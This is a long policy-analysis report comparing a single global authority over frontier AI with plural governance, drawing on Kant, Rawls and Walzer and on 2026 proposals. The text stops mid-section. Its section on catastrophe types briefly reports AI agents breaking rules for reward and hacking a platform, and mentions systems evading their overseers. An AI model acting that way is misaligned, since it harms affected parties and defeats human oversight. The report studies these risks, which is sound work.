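# One global authority over frontier AI, or many: which carries less catastrophic risk?

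## What it means to concentrate authority over AI

A handful of private companies in a few countries build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some researchers and political leaders want a single international body with binding power over those systems, because they expect rival states and companies to neglect safety as they race to be first. Others think such a body would be more dangerous than the rivalry, because nobody outside it could resist it or correct its errors. They draw on a tradition in political philosophy from Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century to John Rawls and Michael Walzer in the twentieth.

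### Developers, regulators and governments

"Centralising" AI can mean having fewer organisations that build it, fewer bodies that make rules for it, or fewer governments in the world. People who argue about one of these often end up arguing about another.

A few firms in a few jurisdictions already control frontier model development, deployment, cloud services and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), according to Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). Many more developers would like to join them. A 2020 survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that handles most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. There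 are also proposals to merge the leading efforts. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines a single Western project modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. It predicts less racing between Western companies, finds China's response unclear, and tentatively suggests that the merger would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power.

Such a merger would not change the number of regulators. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralisation as the degree to which the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues falls to a single global institution. The paper treats centralisation as a spectrum. Trade is near the centralised end, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate and sometimes overlapping agreements cover the environment.

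A single authority over frontier AI would be much narrower than a world government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes world government as all humankind under one common political authority. A full world state would hold supreme coercive power over the whole earth on all matters. An AI authority would also bind every state and developer, but only on one technology, leaving taxes, borders and police to the states.

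The number of regulators and the number of developers can vary independently. Companies in a dozen countries could compete under one global regulator. Or one company could pull so far ahead that nobody else builds frontier AI, while the US, the EU and China each apply their own rules to it. Rendall and colleagues distinguish the two when they list proposals for governing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Some writers want an international agency to regulate it. Others want to put advanced research into an international monopoly, which would change who builds AI as well as who supervises it.

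The separation may not hold in two cases. The first is very fast AI progress. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which progress is so rapid that the first project to build AGI decides what happens to the world, including whether to hand any power back. A single developer would then be something close to a government, even though nobody had set one up. How likely this is depends on how fast, large and concentrated the acceleration turns out to be.

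An authority with a narrow mandate can also affect matters outside it. Cihon and colleagues recall that the WTO's trade rules became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Control of computing power would reach further, since it would affect almost every use of AI. Anyone who says that an AI authority would govern only AI has to explain what would keep it within that limit as more of the economy comes to run on AI.

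### A ladder of powers

How much power a global body concentrates depends on what it is allowed to do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions for international institutions, from safety research and expert consensus to auditing developers and controlling inputs such as chips. We can build a ladder of authority by ranking the functions that restrain states and developers by how much freedom they remove, then adding force and monopoly at the top.

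| Power | What the body may do | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Publish findings that bind nobody | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Set standards | Write common rules that states put into national law | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Verify | Check that states and developers keep to the rules | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| License | Forbid anyone to train or release a system without permission | None worldwide; national drug regulators work this way |
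| Compel | Answer refusal with sanctions, a cut-off of chips, or force | UN Security Council, subject to its members' vetoes |
| Own and run | Operate the only frontier project that the rules allow | Atomic Development Authority, an American proposal of 1946 that states never adopted |

The ladder measures power over one technology, unlike the continuum on which Walzer placed whole world orders according to how centralised they are.

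Most disputes about "a global AI authority" depend on which rung of the ladder the authority would occupy. An advisory panel carries little risk of world tyranny, but it is also unlikely to do much to prevent a reckless race. People who fear these different dangers may both say "international institution" without realizing that they mean different things. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Maas and Villalobos sorted 47 proposals into seven types, only one of which concerned enforcing standards or restrictions. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, asks UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states. Those functions put it on the lower half of the ladder.

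The lower powers may not be enough to reduce geopolitical risk, which is what advocates care about most. In the mapping by Ho and colleagues, common standards help make development safer but do nothing for geopolitical risk. They mark monitoring compliance and controlling inputs as clearly useful for that purpose. This is a judgement rather than a test result, but it makes sense because a state that distrusts its rival gains little from the rival's promise to follow a standard.

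Much therefore depends on verification, which means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a party keeps to an agreement. Licences and sanctions depend on it too, because an authority cannot punish a breach it has not detected. Inspectors can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is not easily counted, and that present methods of assessing what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists licences built into hardware that could detect unauthorised code as a subject for future research. An authority might therefore have the legal right to verify compliance long before it has the means.

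In the most concentrated arrangement, only one institution may build frontier AI. Ho and colleagues also propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international public-private partnership that would develop advanced AI and spread access to it, but this would add a developer without forbidding others to build. To remain a monopoly, a single institution would need the power to verify that no one else is building frontier AI and to compel anyone who is to stop.

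Each step up also makes members harder to recruit. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between breadth (how many states join) and depth (how much they must do). Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A body with strong powers may end up governing only the states that were willing to accept them, and the states that matter most for AI have the most to give up by joining.

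### Four kinds of catastrophe

Catastrophic risk in this report means the chance of harm on the scale of civilisation, which need not involve mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates human extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over their future. It stresses that avoiding one of these outcomes does not rule out the others. Four causes of catastrophic risk matter for the choice between one authority and many, and a step that reduces one can easily increase another.

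Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer stop or correct them. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes this more likely because it leaves less time for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its designers mean it to have. As evidence that systems already break rules in pursuit of reward, they cite investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an authority ended the race by merging every frontier developer into one project, the danger of losing control would fall because engineers would have years for testing. But the danger of tyranny would rise, because the project's directors would have sole command of the most powerful technology in existence, and the more obedient the engineers made the technology, the more power the directors would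 have. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if some humans controlled an AGI able to dominate everyone else, power would be concentrated to an unparalleled degree, and plausibly no human can be trusted with it.

Misuse is deliberate harm by people, such as a group using AI to engineer a pandemic. Misuse that starts in a country with lax rules can also harm countries with strict ones. An authority could require every developer to install the same approved safeguards, so that the group could not turn to a less careful developer. But if the approved monitoring method also misses signs that a system is evading its overseers, every developer will miss them, and the requirement that reduces misuse will raise the chance of losing control.

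Fear of being overtaken could lead to war between powers. States that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first, and Rendall and colleagues think nuclear powers might risk doing the same over AI, especially if they saw the rival's systems improving at runaway speed. They add that states might hold back because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or because an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Inspectors who could assure Washington and Beijing that neither was about to gain a decisive lead would weaken the motive to strike. But they would need access to data centres and perhaps to the models themselves, and an inspector who sold what he saw could give a terrorist group a dangerous system.

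Lasting global tyranny is the rule of one state or group over everyone, with no way to remove it. Capture is the use of a public body's powers for the ends of one state, company or small group. Cihon and colleagues give the example of undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Lock-in is a situation that the people living under it can no longer change. Mild forms are common in institutions. For example, the International Labour Organization struggled in the 1990s to reform its own rules of participation. The catastrophic form would be a captured authority with AI strong enough to put down any attempt at reform. Dividing authority among many states makes that less likely, because whoever captures one government still faces the others. But it also leaves each government free to race the others to develop AI, which brings back the danger of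 losing control of it.

Although these examples don't show how large the effects are, they do show that the claim that concentrating authority lowers the risk is incomplete unless it specifies which risk, and what happens to the other three. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about merging AGI projects, and warns that treating one problem as the only one that matters could make things worse.

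### One authority compared with what?

The useful comparison is between the total chance of any of the four catastrophes under a single authority, including the risk while states set it up, and the total chance under the arrangement likely to exist without it.

When the probabilities are small, adding them gives a close enough estimate of the total risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that without the authority there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI and a 1 per cent chance of lasting tyranny, and that the other two risks stay the same throughout. An authority that cuts the first to 5 per cent and raises the second to 4 per cent lowers their sum from 11 per cent to 9. If tyranny rises to 8 per cent instead, the sum is 13 per cent, and the authority has increased the total risk even though it reduced the risk of losing control as intended. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate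 a real probability of extinction, and the comparison mostly has to rest on whether each risk rises or falls, and roughly by how much.

The likely alternative is a plural regime, in which several states or bodies make and enforce rules on frontier AI with no common authority above them. More exactly, it is a regime complex, a set of overlapping and loosely coordinated institutions, none of which ranks above the others. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected AI governance to take this form and pointed to climate policy, where UN treaties, a scientific panel, development banks and a coalition of cities all work on the same problem. It also noted that such arrangements leave gaps, duplicate work and invite forum shopping, which means choosing whichever jurisdiction or institution has the most convenient rules. For example,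 Cihon and colleagues describe how developed countries moved the question of intellectual property in trade from one UN body to another and then into the WTO, over the protests of developing countries.

As of late 2026, many authorities govern AI, but only lightly. Chesterman calls international responses fragmented, unevenly representative and overwhelmingly non-binding. In 2024 a UN advisory body, for which he was principal researcher, found that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important initiatives and about a hundred had joined none. Most binding law is domestic or regional, and the European Union's AI Act is the leading example. The United States has shown real power through its export controls on advanced chips, but its policy changes sharply. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of certain advanced models (the numbers that make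 up a trained system), and the next administration declined to enforce them. By 2026 that administration had provided for voluntary government review of frontier models before release, using classified benchmarks.

Comparisons of central and fragmented authority can be unfair in either direction. An advocate of centralization can compare this patchwork with an impartial and competent world body, and a critic can compare a captured world body with a community of prudent states that does not exist. Cihon and colleagues found that the answer depends heavily on how the central body is designed. A well-designed one could do better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one that nobody can replace could do worse.

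Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as when the First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second World War to the UN. If he is right, a world that rejects a single authority now may still get one later, set up hastily by governments after a disaster. Any estimate of the plural regime's risk should include that possibility.

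## Why Kant, Rawls and Walzer feared a world state

Kant, Rawls and Walzer all thought that a world of fully independent states was dangerous. Kant called it a condition of war. Rawls would have denied states their traditional freedom to fight for their own advantage, and Walzer expected such a world to cycle through war, conquest and rebellion. They still rejected the most obvious remedy, a world state with supreme power over everybody. They feared somewhat different things, and different evidence would count against each of them.

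### Kant on weak laws and soulless despotism

Kant thought that people living without a state must accept common laws to be secure, and that reason requires the same of states. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he called the result a world republic. But he also wrote there that separate states, even under a constant risk of war, are better than a "universal monarchy", in which one power outgrows the others and absorbs them. Kleingeld (2006), in *Defending the Plurality of States*, traces the phrase to older debates about the ambitions of rulers such as the emperor Charles V and Louis XIV of France.

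Kant gave his reason in part of a single sentence, which Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), quotes in full. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. The further a government's rule extends, the less force its laws have.
2. A universal monarchy rules the whole earth, so its laws have the least force of all.
3. Where laws have little force, those in power rule by their own will, and that is despotism.
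4. Despotism on this scale destroys the "seed of good" from which reform could grow.
5. With neither effective laws nor any prospect of reform, the state finally falls apart into anarchy.
6. Separate states can avoid this, and a league among them can prevent at least some wars.

Conclusion: separate states are better than a universal monarchy.

Kant does not state the third premise, but it follows fairly naturally from what he meant by despotism. In a republican government, one body makes the laws and another carries them out. A despot does both, and so treats the public will as his private will. The number of rulers doesn't matter, and Kant thought a democracy without this separation of powers was despotic too. A despot doesn't have to be cruel either. Kant's example of the greatest despotism imaginable was a government that treated its subjects as children and decided how they should be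 happy.

The fourth premise is harder to defend, because Kant expected ordinary despotisms to reform gradually. Fang explains why a world state would be different by looking at how Kant thought reform happens. If people can speak freely, they argue about the laws that affect them, get better at judging those laws, and eventually oppose the bad ones openly, which rulers cannot ignore. Fang thinks a world state would break this process in two places. Its decisions would be so remote and general that few people would see what they had to do with their own lives, and most would stop paying attention. Its rulers would also have no foreign rivals. Kant believed that competition between states forces rulers to leave their subjects some freedom, because a strong state needs wealth, and trade and industry do not flourish without freedom. In a 1786 essay, he even said that only the danger of war still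 moderated despotism.

These are predictions about how governments behave, so evidence can count for or against them. The premise about laws losing their force looks weak today. India has more people than the whole world had when Kant wrote, and its voters still remove governments. Fang accepts that technology may solve the problem of governing at a distance, but doubts that it would make people care about distant decisions. Fang cites a 2020 review by Joshua McDonnell, which found that people participate less in politics in larger communities. But the review covered research on municipalities, and its finding may not hold for a world state. In many countries, more people also vote in national elections than in local ones, which suggests that they respond to the stakes as well as to distance.

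The premise about competition is the hardest to test, since no state has ever been without neighbours. Historians could ask whether empires became more arbitrary when their rivals weakened. Kleingeld points out in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that Kant also thought war and the threat of war restrict citizens' freedom and use up money that states could spend on education. If he was right, the end of rivalry would remove one pressure for freedom and another against it, and it isn't obvious which is stronger.

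### Would a freely formed federation be different?

Kleingeld argues that most readers have misunderstood Kant's objection. On her reading, he opposed a dominant state or group of states creating a world government by absorbing or coercing the others. His long-term ideal was a federation that states joined freely, keeping their own governments but accepting common laws that the federation could enforce. The voluntary league was a first step towards it.

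In her reconstruction, Kant treats individuals and states differently. Individuals in a lawless condition have no legal rights to lose, so he regards even a bad state as an improvement and allows them to force one another into it. States already have their own laws. If a powerful group forces them into a union, the group sets the terms and may destroy rights their citizens have.

Kleingeld, though, thinks Kant's main objection is that forcing a people into a federation takes away a decision that belongs to them, not that the results might be bad. If the risk of bad results were his main concern, free republics could be justified in forcing a tyranny into their federation for its people's own good, and Kant does not allow that. Those people may want to be rid of their tyrant without wanting to join this particular union.

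On this reading, Kant's objection is a moral claim about consent, so no study of how large states perform could refute it. The objection would not apply to a world government that every people had freely chosen to join.

Kleingeld has good evidence that Kant took this possibility seriously. Kant says more than once that reason requires a state of states, and he did not criticise the American states for forming a union. Some readers think he dismissed the idea as self-contradictory because a state of states would be a single state. Kleingeld replies that the contradiction lies elsewhere. A law *between* states presupposes several states, so it cannot rest on the assumption that there is only one.

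Fang disputes this reading of the despotism passages. Kant accepted that most states began in violence, and whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now. If he had objected only to the use of force, he would have had little reason to reject a world state once it existed. Fang also points to *On the Common Saying* (1793), where Kant warns that a world constitution might lead to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened more than once in states that grew too large. This warning is about what the government would become. Fang concludes that even a republican world state that everyone joined voluntarily would be undesirable.

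The text partly supports each of them. In 1795 Kant was attacking a power that swallows its neighbours, as Kleingeld says. But his reason, that laws weaken as rule extends, applies however the state began. Kleingeld herself notes that in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he thought a state of states covering the earth would be too large to govern or to protect its members, so humanity could approach perpetual peace but never fully reach it. That objection would apply to a voluntary federation too, but the failure it describes is weakness, not tyranny. The most defensible reading is probably that Kant thought size would make any world government weak, and that he expected outright despotism where a single head ruled with no self-governing states beneath it.

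Fang's own mechanism also counts less against a federation, because citizens could still argue about the affairs of their own states. Fang replies that local politics cannot restrain a supreme government, since in Kant's theory local bodies have only the powers that government delegates to them. This is true of a unitary state, but the members of a federation can have powers that the centre did not give them and cannot lawfully take back. A world federation would still have no outside rivals, however.

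Critics have long doubted that Kant's league would achieve anything in the meantime. Friedrich Gentz objected in 1800 that a free treaty among states lasts only as long as none of them has both the will and the power to break it. Kleingeld answers that a permanent body for arbitration could settle some disputes that would otherwise become wars, even though it could not stop a determined aggressor. How often this happens is an empirical question that is hard to answer because, unlike a league's failures, the wars it prevented cannot be seen.

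### Rawls's dilemma

Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, sets out principles for a peaceful society of "peoples". He preferred that word to "states" because states had traditionally claimed two powers of sovereignty that did not suit his purpose: a right to go to war for their own ends, and a free hand in dealing with their own populations. He disposes of world government in one sentence of section 4, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, and he begins it by saying that he is following Kant. By world government he means a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally exercise. His argument is short:

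1. Under a world government, various regions and peoples would try to gain political freedom and autonomy.
2. If the government were strong enough to hold them down, it would be a global despotism.
3. If it were not, it would be a fragile empire with frequent civil strife.

Conclusion: a just world order should not include a world government.

This adds very little to Kant. Kant described despotism followed by anarchy, and Rawls made them alternatives. Where Kant blamed the weakening of laws, Rawls blames the desire of peoples to govern themselves, but he doesn't explain why a world government could never satisfy that desire. Kleingeld calls the appeal to Kant a short cut that spared Rawls from having to discuss a world federation. On her reading, Kant's reasons count against a hegemonic state that absorbs the others, so they cannot justify rejecting every kind of world government.

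The dilemma rests on a forecast that regions and peoples would rebel against a world government. If the government left them enough self-rule, it might face no serious revolt and so have none to crush, a third outcome that the dilemma leaves out. The record of existing states with many peoples is mixed. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Switzerland has kept several language groups together in one federation, and so has India, though it has had to fight separatist insurgencies. None of these cases is on a world scale, but they suggest that the risk of revolt depends a good deal on how a state shares power.

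Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian who wrote about international politics in the mid-twentieth century, had already raised a version of this worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a world government would need authoritarian methods to rule as long as the world lacked the social and cultural basis for political unity. His version is more plausible than Rawls's because he named a condition under which the danger would pass.

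Other liberal philosophers have objected that Rawls left out the options between sovereign states and an all-powerful world state. Debra Satz considers the choice a false dilemma. Thomas Pogge proposes dividing final authority, so that central institutions could enforce the law on some matters while states kept the last word on others. This system would have a government at the world level but would not be the "unified political regime" that Rawls described.

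Rawls accepts more international authority than his dismissal of world government might suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he allows for cooperative associations and federations among peoples. Organisations such as an ideal United Nations, with authority over all peoples, could condemn unjust institutions inside a country and, in grave cases of human rights violations, impose economic sanctions or even intervene with military force. He also wants institutions that restrain outlaw states and help societies whose circumstances prevent them from establishing decent government on their own. He therefore objected to a single government with the full powers that a central government has at home, not to all coercive power above the state.

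Kleingeld finds this position unstable. Rawls expects that well-ordered peoples would have no reason to fight one another, so their confederation would not need the power to enforce its rulings. But Kant thought that even good-natured people who love justice need a state, presumably because they can honestly disagree about what justice requires, and Kleingeld applies this to peoples. When peoples disagree in this way, either the confederation can impose a settlement, in which case it has started to become the federation that Rawls left out, or nobody can settle the dispute.

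A defender of Rawls could point to the political scientist Michael Doyle's finding that democracies do not wage war on each other, even though they have had disagreements. It is uncertain how far one can extrapolate from this. Walzer (2013), in *International Society*, suggests that democracies have kept the peace partly because they had common enemies and built alliances against them. A world made up entirely of well-ordered peoples would have no such enemies.

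### Walzer's continuum

Unlike Rawls, Walzer looks closely at the arrangements that lie between a world state and a world of sovereign states. His essay, which began as a 1999 lecture and was also published as "Governing the Globe", places seven possible world orders on a line according to how centralised they are. They are ideal types, though one is close to the present world.

| Arrangement, from unity to division | Who holds power |
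|---|---|
| Global state | One government, which rules individuals directly |
| Multinational empire | One dominant nation, which rules the other nations |
| Federation | A central government, and member states with guaranteed powers |
| Third degree of pluralism | States, strong global organisations, civic associations and regional unions |
| Second degree of pluralism | States and today's global organisations, under pressure from much stronger civic associations |
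| First degree of pluralism | States, limited by weak global organisations, much as now |
| Anarchy | Sovereign states alone |

Walzer judges each arrangement by how well it can promote peace, distributive justice, cultural pluralism and individual freedom. He warns at the start that these goals conflict, so he doesn't expect any arrangement to do best on all four.

The global state does well on peace, since it would leave no separate states to fight. It could also move resources from rich countries to poor ones, though it might not choose to. It fails on cultural pluralism. Walzer argues that every lasting state needs its citizens' loyalty, and that to win it the state must express a political culture of its own. He does not see how one political culture could accommodate the range of religions and ways of life that exist today. Some survive only because they can keep a degree of separation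 that a world government would not permit. Even a government committed to toleration would therefore override their interests and repress at least some of their public expression.

He reads Kant's warning about despotism this way, with groups in more danger than individuals. This interpretation of Kant is doubtful. Fang, criticising a similar reading by other scholars, says that Kant did not think a state's unity depended on a shared culture, and that he feared the loss of individual freedom. But Walzer's argument can stand without Kant. It is partly conceptual, because Walzer defines the global state as one that deals directly with individuals, and any state that gave groups legal autonomy would, in his scheme, have moved some way towards division. It is also partly an empirical claim about how much difference a central government can tolerate. One source of evidence is how large existing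 states treat their religious and national minorities, which varies a great deal.

Empires have often done better on this test. Under the Ottoman millet system, for instance, religious communities had partial legal autonomy, and Walzer thinks such arrangements have been the most stable regimes of toleration in history. But the ruling nation can revoke that autonomy at any time. An empire also does not protect individuals, who may be trapped in an oppressive community, and does not try to distribute wealth fairly.

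A federation would better protect individual freedom, because oppressed citizens could appeal to its courts. But Walzer doubts that it would do much about inequality, since the richest and most powerful members would dominate the centre and allow redistribution only within limits that suited them. A centre strong enough to overrule them would be dangerous to every member. He also expects the member states to become politically alike. They would all become democracies in time, but more through pressure from the centre than through their own citizens' efforts. Walzer is a democrat, but he does not want his preference enforced everywhere. Peoples without a state when the federation was formed would have no sure place in it, and people whom the federation failed would have no outside body to appeal to and no other country to move to.

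At the other end of the line, sovereignty protects the cultures that have it. But populations are mixed and natural resources are unevenly spread, so giving every group its own state would be bloody. Anarchy also leads to war and conquest, Walzer argues, and the resulting empires provoke rebellion and secession, and the cycle repeats.

Today's global organisations modify this condition but do not cure it. Wars between states have become less common, but civil wars and massacres continue, and global inequality has not fallen. Walzer thinks a much stronger international civil society of human rights groups, labour unions and environmental movements would help by pressuring governments. But such groups usually arrive late. Their volunteers are more likely to look after the victims of a plague than to enforce public health measures before it breaks out. They also work alongside multinational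 corporations, which have far more money and staff.

Walzer settles on the third degree of pluralism, which adds regional federations such as the European Union and makes the global organisations much stronger. He is proposing large changes to the present order. The UN would have its own military force, but could use it only with the agreement of the Security Council or a very large majority of the General Assembly. A world court could make arrests, but would have to seek UN support if a state resisted. The World Trade Organization would enforce labour and environmental standards, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund would regulate flows of capital. Each of these bodies would have its own government, without tight coordination from the UN, so that none could become the centre.

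His reasoning comes down to this:

1. Peace, justice, cultural pluralism and freedom all matter, and they conflict.
2. Sovereign states without stronger ties between them endanger these values.
3. A single centre strong enough to control the states could become a tyranny, and rulers fit to be trusted with it do not exist.
4. Where many agents can act, a failure in one place can prompt action in another, and a success can serve as a model.

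Conclusion: the best arrangement has many centres of power, with enough ties between them to restrain the states.

The argument depends heavily on its last premise, which is an empirical claim. The premise holds if the various agents fail for different reasons, but not if they all wait for each other or all lack the will to act. Walzer, who finished his first draft just before NATO began to bomb Serbia in 1999, uses an example that is awkward for this premise. He describes the disaster in the former Yugoslavia as a failure of political will in a world that already had many agents. He answers that a structure built for strong action can produce reckless and cruel acts as easily as wise ones.

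He is frank about what his choice costs. It means giving up the hope that a single law could make the world more equal, and the hope of ending violence everywhere and forever. It also means giving up the idea of a single citizenship for all human beings. He then describes three ways in which the arrangement could fail:

- **Peace.** Wars between states would be rare, but a civil war could turn into ethnic cleansing or genocide, and no particular agent would have the duty to stop it. Vietnam ended the killing in Cambodia by acting alone. Another time the debate might go on for too long.
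- **Equality.** The world's poor would have many organisations to speak for them, but no global arena in which to combine their strength against those who oppose redistribution.
- **Freedom.** People's rights would depend on where they lived, since many different bodies would enforce them, and the results would be uneven.

Walzer accepts these failures because he thinks the third degree of pluralism carries the smallest risk of global tyranny. Walzer (1999), in *International Society*, said that it "may" pose the smallest risks. By 2013 he had dropped the "may", but the new version offers no new evidence. He also doesn't estimate how likely tyranny would be under a federation, the nearest more unified alternative. A reader could accept his account of the weaknesses of pluralism and federation and still prefer a federation, if they thought a genocide nobody stops was more likely than global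 tyranny.

### The case for a world state

The boldest argument for a world state came from Kant's contemporary Anacharsis Cloots, who started from the same social contract theory. Cloots was a Prussian baron who joined the French Revolution, won a seat in the National Convention in 1792 and was guillotined in 1794. As Kleingeld reconstructs his reasoning, people form a state to protect their rights, but separate states have no common law between them, so their citizens still live under the threat of war and pay for armies and trade barriers. A league would not solve this, he argued, because nobody can make sovereign members keep the peace, and members that give up their sovereignty are no longer states. He concluded that the whole human race should form one republic, with a single elected legislature and no separate states.

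The argument shows that a theory of rights cannot simply take separate states for granted, but it is weak in claiming that sovereignty is all or nothing. Under a scheme like Pogge's, states could hand over the power to make war and keep most of their other powers. Kleingeld adds that Cloots overlooks how much citizens of a just, democratic state value that citizenship. Cloots's career illustrates Kleingeld's other worry, about force. He hoped France would expand to cover the world, and when its armies conquered Belgium he wanted France to annex the country, while his opponents wanted to make it a federated republic.

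Nuclear weapons gave the idea a more practical basis. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons. Such practical arguments have gained ground again in recent years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the political theorist Luis Cabrera among the writers involved, and also in connection with the view that stronger institutions above the state can help democracies live up to their own values.

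Alexander Wendt, an American theorist of international relations, goes further and argues that a world state is inevitable. In the summary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from the idea that states, like individuals, struggle for recognition. Great powers can ignore the demands of weaker ones while they are safe from them. As destructive technology spreads, they lose that safety, and it becomes harder for them to keep privileges that no enforceable law supports. Wendt expects the process to end in a common authority with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. (Daniel Deudney, whose work on destructive technology he drew on, has since argued for a system of mutual restraint instead.)

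Wendt's world state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to others. National armies could continue to exist, and no single leader would need to have the final say. This is a strong reply to Walzer, whose argument about culture was aimed at a government that demands loyalty from every individual on earth. It is a weaker reply to Kant, because whoever controlled the use of force might still come to use it for private ends. Wendt's theory is also hard to test as a forecast, since its supporters can treat every failure to form a world state as a delay. Even if the forecast is right, that wouldn't show that the result will be good.

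Other defenders of a world state argue that pluralism may depend on one. Nancy Kokaz argues that global capitalism is weakening local communities, and that protecting them may require a global state powerful enough to control capitalism. Catherine Lu suggests that only a world state may be able to give every state the conditions for effective self-government. Both think the existing system of states protects cultures and peoples less well than Walzer hopes. Whether a world state would protect them better depends on its government's aims, and Walzer doubts that suitable rulers could be found.

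The simplest objection to all three philosophers is that separate states are often despotic themselves. Charles Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that sovereign states often cause violations of their own citizens' rights. In 1945, the writer Emery Reves called the nation-state the modern Bastille. To show that a world state would be worse, one has to compare the oppression that a divided world produces year after year with how likely a global tyranny is, how severe it would be and how long it would last, rather than show only that it is possible.

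Historians can measure the first of these roughly, by counting how many people have lived under despots and for how long. No comparable record exists for the second, and Kant, Rawls and Walzer did not try to estimate it. Their strongest reply is that separate tyrannies have neighbours and rivals, so they rarely all last equally long. But other states protect someone living under a tyrant now only if they are willing to put pressure on the tyrant or let that person in.

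## What the proposed authorities would be able to do

Kant, Rawls and Walzer feared a government with power over everything, and the main proposals for governing AI stop well short of that. The least ambitious would create a body that can call states to a meeting, and the most ambitious would give one project the sole right to build the most advanced systems. How much power each would concentrate depends on who makes the decisions, what prompts the body to act, what it can inspect or forbid, and what happens to a state or company that refuses to comply.

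### Setting standards and calling meetings

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Its signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

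Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. But the call itself provides for much less. It isn't binding, creates no agency, specifies no thresholds and sets up no compulsory global testing, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Its phrase "enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to sending inspectors. Nothing in the call would let the institution forbid a training run or punish anyone, so it would have relatively little power.

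If states meet when a system crosses a capability threshold, the system may already exist by the time they meet. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that people often learn what a system can do only after a developer has trained it, or even released it. The stronger designs therefore base the trigger on the amount of computation used in training, which is a cruder measure of danger but one that a developer can estimate in advance.

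The list that the President of Finland published on 21 September has 22 names, from 20 states and the European Commission. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The list remains open to new signatories, but the American president told the UN that week that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

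The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the call, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. A second declaration, the "Paris Call for AI Safety and Security", followed on 9 November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. All these states except France had already signed in September. (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also lists Japan, but the Canadian prime minister's office did not, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026).) The American and Chinese governments,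 Google and Meta did not sign.

The Paris signatories made more specific promises. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they will develop a common way to evaluate models, publish non-sensitive results in a public repository, and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers agreed to build ways to shut down their systems, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. However, the signatories agreed only to study a mechanism for international cooperation, not to create a new institution. The declaration is also voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

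### Inspecting the regulators

The heads of OpenAI had suggested a stronger body in May 2023, one like the IAEA that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They thought projects close to superintelligence would eventually need it.

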